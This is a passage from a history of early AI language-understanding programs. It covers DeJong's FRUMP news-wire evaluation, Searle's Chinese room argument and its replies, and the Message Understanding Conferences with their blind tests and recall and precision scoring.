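| Scripty news stories | 121 | 9% |
| Stories for which it had a script | 29 | 38% |
| Stories it attempted | 22 to 25 | 44–50% |

The last row is a range because DeJong's tables give different counts of the stories for which FRUMP opened the wrong script. With either count, a summary FRUMP produced that day had at best about an even chance of being fully correct. Someone who relied on FRUMP for all the news would have missed or been misinformed about nearly all of it.

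FRUMP came close on two more stories, where it recognised a meeting but got some details wrong. It ignored 13 stories, including four about fires, even though it had the right script for them. In the remaining cases it chose the wrong script, often because it lacked the right one.

DeJong also sorted the errors by cause. Missing words caused 11 and missing scripts caused nine. Complicated sentences caused two, a badly written script caused one, and in the last FRUMP misread a list of people. He concluded that FRUMP would have got twice as many stories right if it had known enough words, and estimated that it needed four or five thousand more.

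He considered April 5 an unusually bad day. On a typical day, he wrote, FRUMP correctly processed about 10% of the stories, because about half were scripty and it had scripts for nearly 30% of those. On April 5 only a third were scripty, and FRUMP had scripts for fewer than a quarter of those.

This explains part of the shortfall. By his usual figures, FRUMP's scripts should fit

0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15,

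or 15% of all stories, which would be about 55 out of 368. On April 5 they fitted 29. But to get 10% of all stories right when its scripts fit 15%, FRUMP must succeed on two-thirds of the stories they fit. At that rate it would have got 19 right on April 5, not 11. So it met fewer suitable stories than usual and also did worse on the ones it met.

Elsewhere in the dissertation, DeJong estimated that FRUMP had an 80% to 90% chance of correctly picking up information from a story if the program had a well-written script for it. Picking up some information is an easier standard than processing the whole story correctly. But even counting the two near misses as successes, the result for April 5 is only 13 out of 29, or 45%. One day is a small sample, but DeJong published no tables for any other day, so his higher figures are hard to check. He also didn't say who decided which stories were scripty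 or which summaries were correct.

Still, this was a much more serious test than SAM or BORIS had faced. The text was unseen. DeJong published results from a bad day when he could have waited for a better one, reported how many stories FRUMP could not handle, and explained the errors.

He wrote in his dissertation's abstract that FRUMP could "correctly process" articles it had never seen. He was less guarded in the abstract of *Prediction and substantiation*, his 1979 article in *Cognitive Science*, where he wrote that the program "routinely understands stories it has never before seen". FRUMP did get several new stories right in a day, so "routinely" is defensible, but that sentence gives no sign that the program could miss 97% of what arrived.

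### Paula Blatt and the Jerusalem bomb

On March 27, 1979, the wire carried a feature about Paula Blatt, a 78-year-old girdle designer in Cleveland. It began by saying that the arrival of pantyhose had "killed her business" and that she had been scheming to make a comeback. FRUMP's summary was "Paula Blatt has been killed."

The error follows from the loop. The word "killed" could describe a death, so FRUMP opened its obituary script and looked for a person who had died. It couldn't interpret the words between "killed" and "Paula Blatt", so it skipped them. It had no information about Blatt, but its name-recognition rules accepted capitalised words, and its list of common first names let it guess that she was a woman. DeJong explained that FRUMP had in effect processed only "killed" followed by her name. It recorded her as the victim with a certainty of 10, the score it gave to facts it treated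 as certain.

Many of FRUMP's errors went away when someone added the missing script, because FRUMP could then choose it over the wrong one. Adding a script could not fix this error, because no script fitted the story. The story was interesting because a likeable old woman was struggling to save her business and because of the comedy of underwear that people were not supposed to mention, and nobody writing scripts in advance would have anticipated either.

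Using grammar would be an easier fix, since the object of "killed" is "business", not "Paula Blatt". DeJong saw this, but he refused to make FRUMP work out the grammar of the whole sentence first. That would have made it much like the earlier programs, and the point of the experiment was to do without a separate parser. He thought the real solution was a predictor with knowledge of people's plans as well as routine events. Wilensky's PAM was a possible model, but it was not nearly robust enough for a news wire, so FRUMP would keep making such mistakes for the time being.

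DeJong's theoretical reason for rejecting the grammatical check is understandable, but rejecting it had a practical drawback. A reader who knew nothing about girdles or business could tell from the sentence's structure that Blatt was alive. FRUMP did use some grammar, as the Serez story shows, but only to look for facts it had already predicted.

The previous day, a bomb had exploded in Jerusalem's Old City at about the time the leaders of Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP reported: "Egypt and Israel have agreed to a treaty." This was true, and the story's first sentence mentioned it, but the story was about the bomb. FRUMP had a script for agreements but none for terrorist bombings, so it reported only the treaty.

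To fix this error, the Yale group added a script for explosions and several new words, then ran the same story again. FRUMP then reported that an explosion in Jerusalem had injured several people. The second run shows that the group could extend the program without redesigning it, but not how well FRUMP would handle other bombing stories, because the group chose the additions after reading this one and to suit it.

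In another case, the group fixed an error by adding just one word. A story about Uganda said that Arab states had pledged money to help President Idi Amin fight an invasion from Tanzania. FRUMP's dictionary didn't include "pledged", and the program reported that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania. After the group added the word, FRUMP reported the aid instead.

### Would the first sentence have done as well?

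DeJong rejected the obvious baseline of copying a story's opening sentence as its summary, even though news stories usually put the main facts first. One story from Colorado began with rescuers pushing through five-foot snowdrifts to reach the wreckage of a plane. Copying that sentence would include the snow but leave out the death, which FRUMP's summary included.

For other stories among DeJong's fourteen, copying the first sentence would have worked better than FRUMP. A report from the West Bank began by saying that Israeli soldiers had fired at Palestinian protesters and killed a young man and a teenage girl. FRUMP's summary was "Israeli Palestinians have voiced dissent." The first sentence would also have been better than FRUMP's summary of the Paula Blatt story and its first attempt at the Jerusalem bomb story. DeJong never scored the two methods on the same day's news, but copying first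 sentences would have given readers something accurate about most of the 268 news stories on April 5.

DeJong wanted FRUMP's output to do more than a copied sentence could. FRUMP produced a record in which a program could look up who did what to whom. Separate programs could generate summaries in several languages from these records, and DeJong printed examples in French, Spanish and Chinese. He warned that these generators were fragile and would very probably produce incorrect sentences for new stories.

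### The sponsor tries to use it

The records were also meant to help predict international crises. Charles McClelland, of the University of Southern California, had shown that a statistic based on recent friendly acts between two countries, such as giving aid, and hostile ones, such as bombing, correlated well with crises between them. FRUMP was to read the news and code these acts automatically, which is why so many of its scripts were about relations between governments.

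Some of FRUMP's thin summaries are more reasonable given this purpose. When the US Surgeon General spent three hours in Havana with Cuba's health minister, FRUMP reported only that the United States had met with Cuba, which was all the coding scheme needed. Other errors become more serious, because a system that recorded Uganda as invading Tanzania would have attributed a hostile act to the wrong side.

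Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, recalled that the part of the Defense Department that had paid for FRUMP wanted to use it for a particular task, which he didn't identify. He remembered the program working in roughly fifty domains and succeeding on about 75% of the stories within them. The number of domains agrees with DeJong's 48 scripts. The success rate is about twice the 38% that DeJong measured on April 5, but close to the two-thirds implied by DeJong's account of a typical day. Schank didn't describe a test that produced the 75% figure. Even with 75% success within those domains, FRUMP would have got about 22 of the 368 stories right on April 5, or 6%.

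To make the program useful, the Yale laboratory hired people to write more knowledge into it. After a year, Schank wrote, its robustness "had only improved slightly", and the sponsor was annoyed. Schank was uneasy too, because he had expected research money to support graduate students, not a staff of coders, and he had little interest in building products at the time.

This trial tested DeJong's prediction that adding the missing scripts and words would pose no theoretical problem. That sounds like the promise he had criticised other builders for making, though he had better grounds for it, since FRUMP already worked on dozens of subjects and his table of errors showed what was missing. But when people spent a year adding knowledge, the improvement he expected didn't come.

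Schank didn't analyse why. One likely reason is that scripts for less common events would go unused on most days, so a coder could write many of them and barely change the daily score. On April 5, only about eight of the 48 scripts fitted any story. New material could also cause new errors, because every script that a word like "killed" or "shook" might trigger was another chance to misread a story about something else.

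### ATRANS

In the early 1980s, Schank founded a company, Cognitive Systems, and intended FRUMP to be its product. He later said the plan failed for business reasons, which he didn't explain. The company instead built ATRANS, which read messages between banks about international payments. The program shared its name with the primitive act for a transfer of possession.

Bank staff had been reading these messages and re-entering the details in the form that the bank's automatic payment system required, which was slow and expensive. Lytinen and Gershman (1986), in *ATRANS Automatic Processing of Money Transfer Messages*, explained that conceptual dependency and scripts suited the task because the subject was so restricted. The language was still difficult because the messages had no fixed format and the program often lacked reliable grammatical clues to which part of a message a word or number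 belonged to.

ATRANS worked well enough for several banks to use it, and the Coast Guard used a version too. Schank described it as a FRUMP with a single, very narrow domain. FRUMP had to handle news on any subject, and scripts fitted only 29 of the 368 stories on the wire on April 5. Nearly all the messages ATRANS received were about how much money should go where, so the coverage problem largely disappeared.

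ATRANS took about thirty person-years to build, not counting the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP. Much of that effort went into details such as the abbreviations banks use for one another's names. The programmers had joined the company to work on artificial intelligence, and Schank thought they could fairly have asked what their work had to do with it.

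## Searle's Chinese room and the replies, 1980–1982

FRUMP's poor results on a day of news wire stories were evidence against that program, but a better one could have avoided the criticism by getting more stories right. In 1980 Searle published an argument that better performance could not rebut, because it assumed that the program already answered every question as well as a person would. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed it with 27 commentaries, including ones by Schank, Abelson and Wilensky, and with Searle's replies.

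### A script, a story and some questions

Searle wrote that he used Schank's work as his example because he knew it better than anything similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the program he had in mind was SAM.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to pass back. He can follow all the rules by looking at the symbols' shapes.

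The man in the room doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch of symbols "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". Nor does he know that they call the symbols he returns "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program".

Suppose the story Searle receives in the room is the one about the burned hamburger. One rule might tell him to cross out a certain line of the script if two particular squiggles occur together in the story. Another might tell him to pass back a particular sign if that line is crossed out. He would then have correctly answered that the customer didn't eat the hamburger, without knowing that the story was about food.

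The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. With practice his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's, so nobody reading both sets could tell that he understands only English.

The Chinese room resembles McDermott's renaming test, but Searle drew a stronger conclusion. He thought that once every symbol was only a shape, no set of rules, however rich, could justify the word "understands".

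### The argument

Searle directed the argument at what he called *strong AI*, whose proponents claimed that a machine running one of Schank's programs literally understands the story, and that the machine and its program explain how people understand stories. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for stating and testing theories of the mind.

His argument against literal understanding has five steps:

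1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' form.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow the same rules by hand and produce the same answers.
3. That person would not understand the Chinese stories.
4. If running the program were enough for understanding, that person would understand them.
5. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

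Step 2 relies on a program being able to run on very different kinds of equipment. Searle cited Weizenbaum's 1976 book, which explains how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Step 4 relies on strong AI's own thesis, which an article in The New York Review of Books summarised as the view that any system with the right program, input and output must have mental states.

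Searle added that Schank's computer has nothing the man in the room lacks, so it understands nothing either. He wrote that he understood some German, though poorly, whereas the computer's understanding was "zero".

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded human beings as machines, and he thought an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He objected to the idea that a program could produce understanding regardless of what it ran on.

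SAM's actual record does not affect this argument, because Searle assumed that the program in the room could answer questions about any story as well as a native speaker. Dreyfus had doubted that rules could ever achieve this.

Searle's case against the claim that programs explain human understanding was weaker, and he admitted that he had not shown the claim to be false. He argued that the program could run without any understanding taking place, so it was at most part of an explanation, and that nobody had given a reason to think it was even that. Evidence from psychology could supply such a reason, and Schank thought it already had.

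### Whose claims were they?

In a footnote, Searle wrote that he was not saying Schank himself was committed to the two claims. He attributed the claim of literal understanding more directly to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver. He reported that they had claimed computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

Schank's group at Yale constantly used the word "understand", even in the title of the 1980 paper *An Integrated Understander*, though one critic, Rosenfelder, writes in *Understanding the Chinese Room* that as far as he knows, Schank never claimed that his program "understood stories". DeJong, at least, used the word to mean only that a program builds a certain kind of representation, which it can do by following rules. Searle's room doesn't refute the claim that a program understands in that sense, because the man in the room could build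 the representation too.

### The systems reply

Searle tried the argument on AI researchers before he published it, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. According to the *systems reply*, from Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the baskets of symbols, and the whole system does understand. This is an objection to step 4, because any understanding that running the program produces need not belong to the man.

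Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

Wilensky, who had written PAM and was by then at Berkeley, defended the systems reply in a commentary. He imagined asking in Chinese whether the system the man had memorised understands Chinese. The system replies that of course it does and asks whether the questioner is joking, but the man, asked the same question in English, says no. Wilensky concluded that there are two systems and that the man can speak for only one of them.

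John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, used Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde to make the same point. In McCarthy (1980), *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, Mr Hyde carries out a process in his head called Dr Jekyll, which conducts a conversation in Chinese. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy argued that Jekyll does, if he meets certain other conditions for understanding.

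Searle's memorising man doesn't refute this. Searle had argued that the system can't understand because it is part of a man who doesn't, but a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man's thumb can fit into a teacup, for example, even though the man can't. When another commentary pressed him on this, Searle denied assuming that a second mind could never exist in his head without his knowledge. He said he assumed that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing what any of the words mean, and that the rules give the system no way to know what they mean. But the two sides disagree about whether rules can provide meaning, so he needed a reason to think they can't, one that didn't depend on the man's ignorance.

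Searle fairly replied that the only reason anyone had offered for thinking that the system understands was that it gives good answers. The room was meant to show that good answers are not enough. Wilensky acknowledged that the systems reply does not establish that any program understands, only that the room does not rule it out.

Searle also warned that the reply would lead to absurd results. It would imply that a stomach understands, because a stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, and so could be described as running a program. McCarthy answered this kind of objection when defending his notorious view that thermostats can have beliefs. He thought it right to ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, it is useful to tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into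 thinking the room is too hot. Saying that a stomach understands Chinese has no similar use.

The size of the rule book matters too. Rosenfelder supposes that a program as good as a person would need at least one three-line rule for each neuron in the brain, with 50 rules to a page. For 86 billion neurons and volumes of a thousand pages, that comes to

86,000,000,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 1,000 = 1,720,000 volumes.

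He guesses that one of Schank's programs had only a few thousand lines. Readers can easily picture a man working through a few thousand lines of rules without learning anything, and much of the argument's appeal comes from that picture. But Searle granted the program perfect answers, which a few thousand lines could not produce. People have no experience of systems with millions of volumes of rules, so their confidence that such a system understands nothing is less reliable. Searle maintained that he could repeat the thought experiment with a system of any size, and he could, but only by asking the man each time whether he understood.

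### The robot reply

The *robot reply*, from Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Unlike SAM, such a robot could see a lobster, pick it up and put it on a plate.

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the position he was attacking, because they concede that understanding takes more than a program. He also thought the reply fails, and imagined the man inside the robot to show why. Some of the man's Chinese symbols now come from the robot's camera, and others move its legs. The man doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do, and he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

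The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but he thought that the right causal connection between symbols and things would be. Searle replied that even if egg foo yung causes a certain symbol to appear, the man in the room who receives the symbol has no way of knowing that. Fodor answered that this only shows nobody has yet found the right kind of connection, though he couldn't say what it was.

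The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Searle what would happen if the robot were Searle's own body. Suppose one rule told him to pass the salt when somebody held up a certain sign. Searle agreed that he would soon work out what the sign probably meant, and that this would be a step towards learning Chinese. He therefore accepted that connections to the world can help someone learn what symbols mean, at least if that person can notice the connections. Defenders of the robot reply still have to explain how a machine could notice them. But Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because he infers that the robot does not understand Chinese from the fact that the man inside does not.

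Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, of the University of Sussex, developed a related idea that doesn't require a body. If the man in the room receives news in Chinese that his house is on fire, he will process the symbols correctly and stay where he is. They thought that understanding a sentence involves letting it affect one's beliefs, motives and decisions. The "so-called understanding programs" of the time had none of these. Sloman and Croucher therefore agreed with Searle that those programs understood nothing, but they thought a program with the right overall design might.

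### The brain simulator reply

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They argued that anyone who denies that the program understands the story must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

Searle found the brain simulator reply an odd one for AI researchers to make, because he had thought the point of strong AI was that one could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagined the man in the room operating a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation copies the pattern of the neurons' activity but not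 the causal powers that enable a brain to produce understanding. He compared it to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet.

Wilensky replied that whether a simulation of understanding really understands depends on what understanding is. If understanding is physical, like rain or digestion, a simulation will not contain it. If it consists of logical relations among symbols, a program that reproduces those relations will really understand, just as a simulated calculator gives real sums.

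This exchange shows the disagreement more exactly than the others, but doesn't resolve it. Searle needed to say which causal powers matter, but he admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states. He allowed that circuit chips might have the necessary powers and called this an empirical question. The philosopher Richard Rorty complained that whenever someone proposed a new model of how the brain works, its special powers would retreat further out of sight. Searle's critics had no proof that a computer simulating understanding actually understands. A computer simulating addition does add, but one simulating rain doesn't produce rain, and they hadn't shown that understanding is like addition in this respect.

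### What Schank and Abelson replied

Schank's commentary conceded more than most. He placed himself in the weak AI camp, "with a will to move to the strong side". He wrote that Searle was "certainly right" that Schank's work didn't support the claims Searle was attacking, and continued, "No program we have written can be said to truly understand yet."

His first reason was that the programs were incomplete, which better programming might fix. His second was that they did not understand in the sense that involves "true empathy of feeling and expression". Unlike McCarthy, he didn't attribute beliefs to thermostats, and he doubted that a program that functioned as if it understood really understood. But he called it an empirical question whether programs could ever understand at that level.

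Schank still claimed that his work explained something about people. He cited six sets of experiments, including those of Bower, Black and Turner, and wrote that all the experimental work to date supported scripts as an explanation of human abilities. This claim was too strong, given the confusions between doctors and dentists that Bower and colleagues had found. But the experiments were the kind of evidence Searle said nobody had offered.

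Schank expected Searle to answer that the experiments supported the theory and not the program. He replied that theories of understanding cover so much detail that nobody can tell whether one is plausible until it runs on a machine. McCarthy disagreed, writing that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. So two of the leading AI researchers who answered Searle each defended only one of the two claims he attacked. McCarthy thought that a program could understand but would not thereby explain anything, while Schank thought that his programs helped to explain human understanding but did not have it.

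Schank ended by saying that the one who understands Chinese in Searle's story is the person who wrote the rules, not the man or the hardware. That person, whom Schank called an AI researcher, must have known a great deal about how the language works. This is a good defence of the work, and Searle agreed that writing those rules would be a great achievement. But it concedes the main point of his argument, because Searle also held that any understanding belonged to the people who wrote and used the program.

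Abelson was less willing to concede. According to Searle's response, Abelson observed that people's understanding of many things, such as arithmetic, is very imperfect. He thought we should therefore "give the computer the benefit of the doubt" if it ever performs as well as we do. Searle answered that humility about ourselves is no reason to credit a program with understanding. Abelson's rule would not have applied to SAM or FRUMP, since neither came close to performing as well as a person.

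The journal printed more criticism in 1982, with contributions from McDermott and the language researcher Yorick Wilks, and a further response from Searle, *The Chinese room revisited*.

### What the argument settles about testing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a broader one about the nature of minds. The narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but can't make it really understand. If that is right, testing a program's answers can't establish that it understands. Testing it on unseen text or altered items wouldn't help, because the man in the room would pass those tests too.

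Searle still accepted behaviour as evidence of a mind. He discussed a robot that combines all the earlier proposals and behaves just like a person. He thought it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it, but that we would change our view if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. On this view, good answers can be evidence that an unfamiliar creature understands, but not once we know that a program produces them.

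Another reply from Yale was that our only evidence that other people understand is their behaviour, so we should judge computers in the same way. Searle said that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. That distinction is legitimate but gives a tester little help, because Searle couldn't say what in the brain produces understanding, or therefore what to look for in a machine.

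If Searle's argument fails, it doesn't follow that SAM understood anything. Someone would still have to find out how many new stories it could handle and whether it used the story to answer questions. Empirical evidence against a program, such as FRUMP's mistaken "Paula Blatt has been killed", applies to that program, and a later one could avoid the mistake. Searle's philosophical argument applies equally to ELIZA, to SAM and to a program that never makes a mistake, as he pointed out when several commentators suggested that better programs would defeat him.

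People sometimes confuse whether a program understands stories with how well it answers questions about them. Searle's Chinese room argument addresses only the first, so a high score on a reading test doesn't refute it. The argument also doesn't show that a program reads badly, and it doesn't challenge a builder who claims only that a program answers questions about new stories.

### Language models

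Searle's five steps do not depend on who wrote the rules. A language model calculates its output from a very large set of numbers fixed during training, and a person could in principle do the calculation by hand without knowing the language. Anyone who accepts the original argument therefore has good reason to apply it to language models. Schank replied that the programmer who wrote the rules is the one who understands, but this reply does not work for a language model, because its rules came from training and not from a programmer.

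The objection about scale is much stronger for language models. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years. It would be no surprise if he couldn't follow the conversation, and we could infer little about the system from his failure.

Philosophers still disagree about how to judge such systems. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that models such as ChatGPT fully understand language and have beliefs and intentions. They start from the models' observable behaviour, such as answering questions, and reject arguments that a model can't understand because it is "just" carrying out some low-level process. Searle's argument begins with such a description. A defender of Searle would reply that inferring understanding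 from behaviour begs the question, as Searle said of the systems reply.

Ned Block, one of the 1980 commentators, returned to the role of biology in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), where he considers whether consciousness might depend on the brain's biological mechanisms as well as on the computations they carry out. If it does, a language model could match a person's answers and still not be conscious. Its lack of consciousness would rule out understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, which Cappelen and Dever's opponents would have to show separately.

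## From demonstrations to blind tests, 1984–1998

Searle's argument was about programs that answered every question perfectly, and no such program existed. By 1984 many AI researchers had a more practical worry. Investors and the military were putting large sums into the field, and its programs might not do what people expected. Drew McDermott, by then at Yale, chaired a panel on the subject at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985).

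McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, a large US military programme would fail to produce its driverless vehicles, Japan would give up its computing project, every start-up would go out of business, and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

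Schank, who was also on the panel, recalled a conversation ten years earlier with Eugene Charniak, who had written about Janet and the paints. Charniak kept telling him that he was promising too much and that the problems were very hard. Schank replied that they were fun, and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty might not be enough.

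Schank admitted more plainly than most builders that a prediction of his had failed, but he didn't say which promises he meant, so he wasn't withdrawing any particular claim about SAM or FRUMP. His main complaint was that researchers now expected too little of themselves and were abandoning hard problems to build products. He also said that because AI had promised so much, some of its researchers had to produce systems that worked.

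### A few examples or many

Schank had tried to do this himself with ATRANS, the program that read bank messages. In his 1991 essay, he concluded that the real test of an AI program was its size, meaning how many cases it could handle. Most earlier programs had been PhD projects in which a student showed that an idea worked on a few examples and then graduated. Finishing the program was almost never anyone's job.

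The best-known program he criticized was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, which discussed and moved toy blocks in a simulated world. By Schank's account, it worked on 31 examples, yet some people claimed it had solved the problem of natural language. As with SAM, a table of stored responses would have given the same results on those examples. People were impressed because they believed SHRDLU's method would also work on other sentences, but a demonstration couldn't show whether it would.

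Experts can also misjudge whether a method will work on many cases, and the only reliable way to find out is to try it on many cases. When Schank arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten. Schank supposed that it compared each sound with ten stored patterns, and he dismissed it because the same method would need hundreds of thousands of patterns to cover English. By 1991 he could imagine a computer using that many.

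He also warned that this would take a lot of work. In real subjects, he wrote, a program for fifty examples is more than ten times the size of a program for five, because of all the possibilities it has to allow for. Outsiders tend to assume it is at most about twice the size.

### The Message Understanding Conferences

By then the US Navy had begun to organise tests on this larger scale. Chinchor, Hirschman and Lewis (1993) write in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* that until 1987 researchers usually built a system and debugged it on a set of examples, sometimes made up, and had "no notion of a 'blind test'" on unseen data. This overlooks DeJong's day-long test on the news wire in 1979, though he tested only his own program.

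Beth Sundheim, of the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, organised the first Message Understanding Conference in 1987. Six groups brought programs that read short naval reports about ship sightings and battles. They had ten reports to practise on and received two new ones at the conference, but there was no set task and no scoring. In 1989 eight groups had to fill in a form about each incident. They marked their own answers by hand, and not all in the same way. The final test had only five reports, and Sundheim wrote in *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that the organisers thought it unwise to publicise the results.

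The third conference, MUC-3, was much larger. Fifteen sites, twelve from industry and three from universities, completed it between October 1990 and May 1991. The task was to extract facts about terrorism in nine Latin American countries from newspaper articles, broadcasts, speeches and rebel communiqués, most of them translated from Spanish. To develop its program, each site received 1,300 sample texts totaling about 400,000 words.

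The organisers kept back another 100 texts for the final test. Each site had to stop changing its program before it copied the test files, and the program then had to process them without human help. If the program crashed on a text, the site could restart it only from the next text.

These rules kept the builders from seeing the test, but the test texts were still much like the sample texts. The organisers had found both sets with the same keyword search. Chinchor and colleagues noted that they had divided the texts without considering their dates or whether several described the same event, so the test could include a bombing that the builders had already read about in another report. Only about 1.6% of the test vocabulary was missing from the sample texts. MUC-3 therefore tested whether a program could handle more news of a familiar kind, not a new subject.

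### Writing the answers in advance

Someone had to read each text and write down the correct answers, which the organisers called an answer key. The participants wrote most of the keys for the sample texts, and the Navy centre wrote those for the test. Lehnert and Sundheim (1991), in *A Performance Evaluation of Text Analysis Technologies*, estimated that writing keys for 100 texts took between two weeks and a month, including time to compare and correct the answers.

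The participants asked scores of questions about what counted as correct, and the organisers settled them with rules that applied equally to everyone, though many were arbitrary. If a bomb exploded in an empty house, only the house counted as a target, not the resident. Students who picked up stones in response to the authorities counted as threatening an attack. Incidents more than two months old were background, and programs were not supposed to report them.

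A scoring program then compared each system's answers with the key. It accepted exact matches, and a person judged the doubtful ones. For the official results, two volunteers rescored the output of all fifteen sites without knowing which site had produced it.

### From a news report to a template

Sundheim printed a short example from the trial run held three months before the final test. It is a Colombian television report from April 1990 about the kidnapping of a senator, Federico Estrada Vélez, in Medellín. He had left home without bodyguards. While he waited at a traffic light, three heavily armed men forced him out of his car and into a blue Renault. Hours later a group called the Extraditables telephoned the police and the media to claim responsibility, and said they would release him with a message for the government. The report ends by mentioning that he had rejected talks between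 the government and drug traffickers the week before.

A program first had to decide whether a report was relevant. About half of the texts were not, including some that the keyword search had found because of phrases like "social explosion". It then had to work out how many incidents the report described and fill in a separate form, or *template*, for each. The kidnapping report needed one template. Some of its slots, such as damage to buildings, didn't apply. The answers for the rest were:

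| Slot | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 April 1990 |
| Type of incident | Kidnapping |
| Category | Terrorist act |
| Individuals responsible | Three heavily armed men |
| Organisation responsible | The Extraditables |
| Confidence about the organisation | Claimed or admitted |
| Victim | Federico Estrada Vélez |
| Number of victims | 1 |
| Type of victim | Government official or political figure |
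| Location | Colombia: Medellín |

The date, the victim and the city are all in the first sentence. The three men are harder to connect to the kidnapping because the sentence about them doesn't contain the word "kidnapped" or the senator's name. The program has to recognise that "him" is the senator and that the struggle at the traffic light is the same incident. The Extraditables appear only in the next paragraph. Five of the sites considered connecting sentences their most serious problem, and none was satisfied with its own solution.

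### Recall and precision

The organisers measured how complete a program's answers were and how accurate they were. They called completeness *recall* and accuracy *precision*, terms they borrowed from research on document searches:

recall = correct answers given ÷ answers in the key

precision = correct answers given ÷ all answers given

Suppose a program fills in eight slots for the kidnapping report and gets six of them right. The key has ten answers, so

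recall = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

precision = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%.

If the program had left the two wrong slots blank, its recall would still be 60%, but its precision would be 100%. A partly right answer, such as "Colombia" without the city, counted as half a correct answer.

Either number alone can mislead. A program that reports only that there was a kidnapping has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. In the earlier example of a program with scripts for 100 of 1,000 stories, the builders' 75% was its precision, and its recall was 7.5%. Reporting both numbers makes it much harder to hide poor coverage.

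Later conferences usually combined them into a single score, the F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 67% for the program with six correct answers. The program that reports only the kidnapping gets 18%, because a high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on the other.

### What the systems scored in 1991

On the final test, according to Sundheim, the leading systems found about 40–50% of the expected information (recall), and about 55–65% of what they reported was correct (precision). Across all fifteen sites, recall averaged 25% and precision 54%. The systems did best at identifying the type of incident, where recall reached 70–80%.

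The organisers also had human baselines. One of the two people who prepared the answer key scored 87% recall and 91% precision against the final version. These scores probably overstate how well a person would do, because the two had first agreed on which incidents to report and then made the key by merging and correcting their own drafts. Lehnert and Sundheim doubted that an experienced person would normally exceed 85% recall.

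A member of the organising committee tried a simple statistical program that chose answers from the words in a text, with no other knowledge of language or terrorism. Most of the systems beat it, but it was competitive at choosing the type and category of an incident. Scores on these slots were therefore weak evidence that a program had worked out who did what to whom.

Programs could also earn points by guessing. If a text named only one terrorist organisation, for example, a program could assume that organisation was responsible. Participants in the trial run thought that such defaults alone might achieve as much as 15% recall, the same as the average for the systems in that run. The average was ten percentage points higher in the final test, though some of the participating sites were different.

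The leaders were thus well above guesswork and well below people.

### Method or effort?

Lehnert, who had moved to the University of Massachusetts, led the group with the highest combined score. Her team had spent about 2.25 person-years on its system, roughly twice the average and more than any other site reported. A colleague congratulated her and asked whether the group had done so well because it had the best system or because it had worked harder. Lehnert wrote that she still couldn't answer, partly because she didn't know whether to count the twenty years of experiments that had led to the method.

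The scores didn't show which method was best either. One of the top four systems had a dictionary of 6,000 words and no formal grammar, while a close competitor had 60,000 words and worked out the grammar of every sentence. Lehnert regarded her group's result as hard evidence for Schank's old view that linguists put too much emphasis on grammar. Sundheim tentatively concluded from the same test that systems that analysed sentence structure did better than the others, and she counted Lehnert's system among those that analysed it.

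They could disagree because the test treated each system as a black box. It checked the performance claim, that a program could fill in templates correctly. Testing a claim about why a program worked would have required changing one part of it and running it again.

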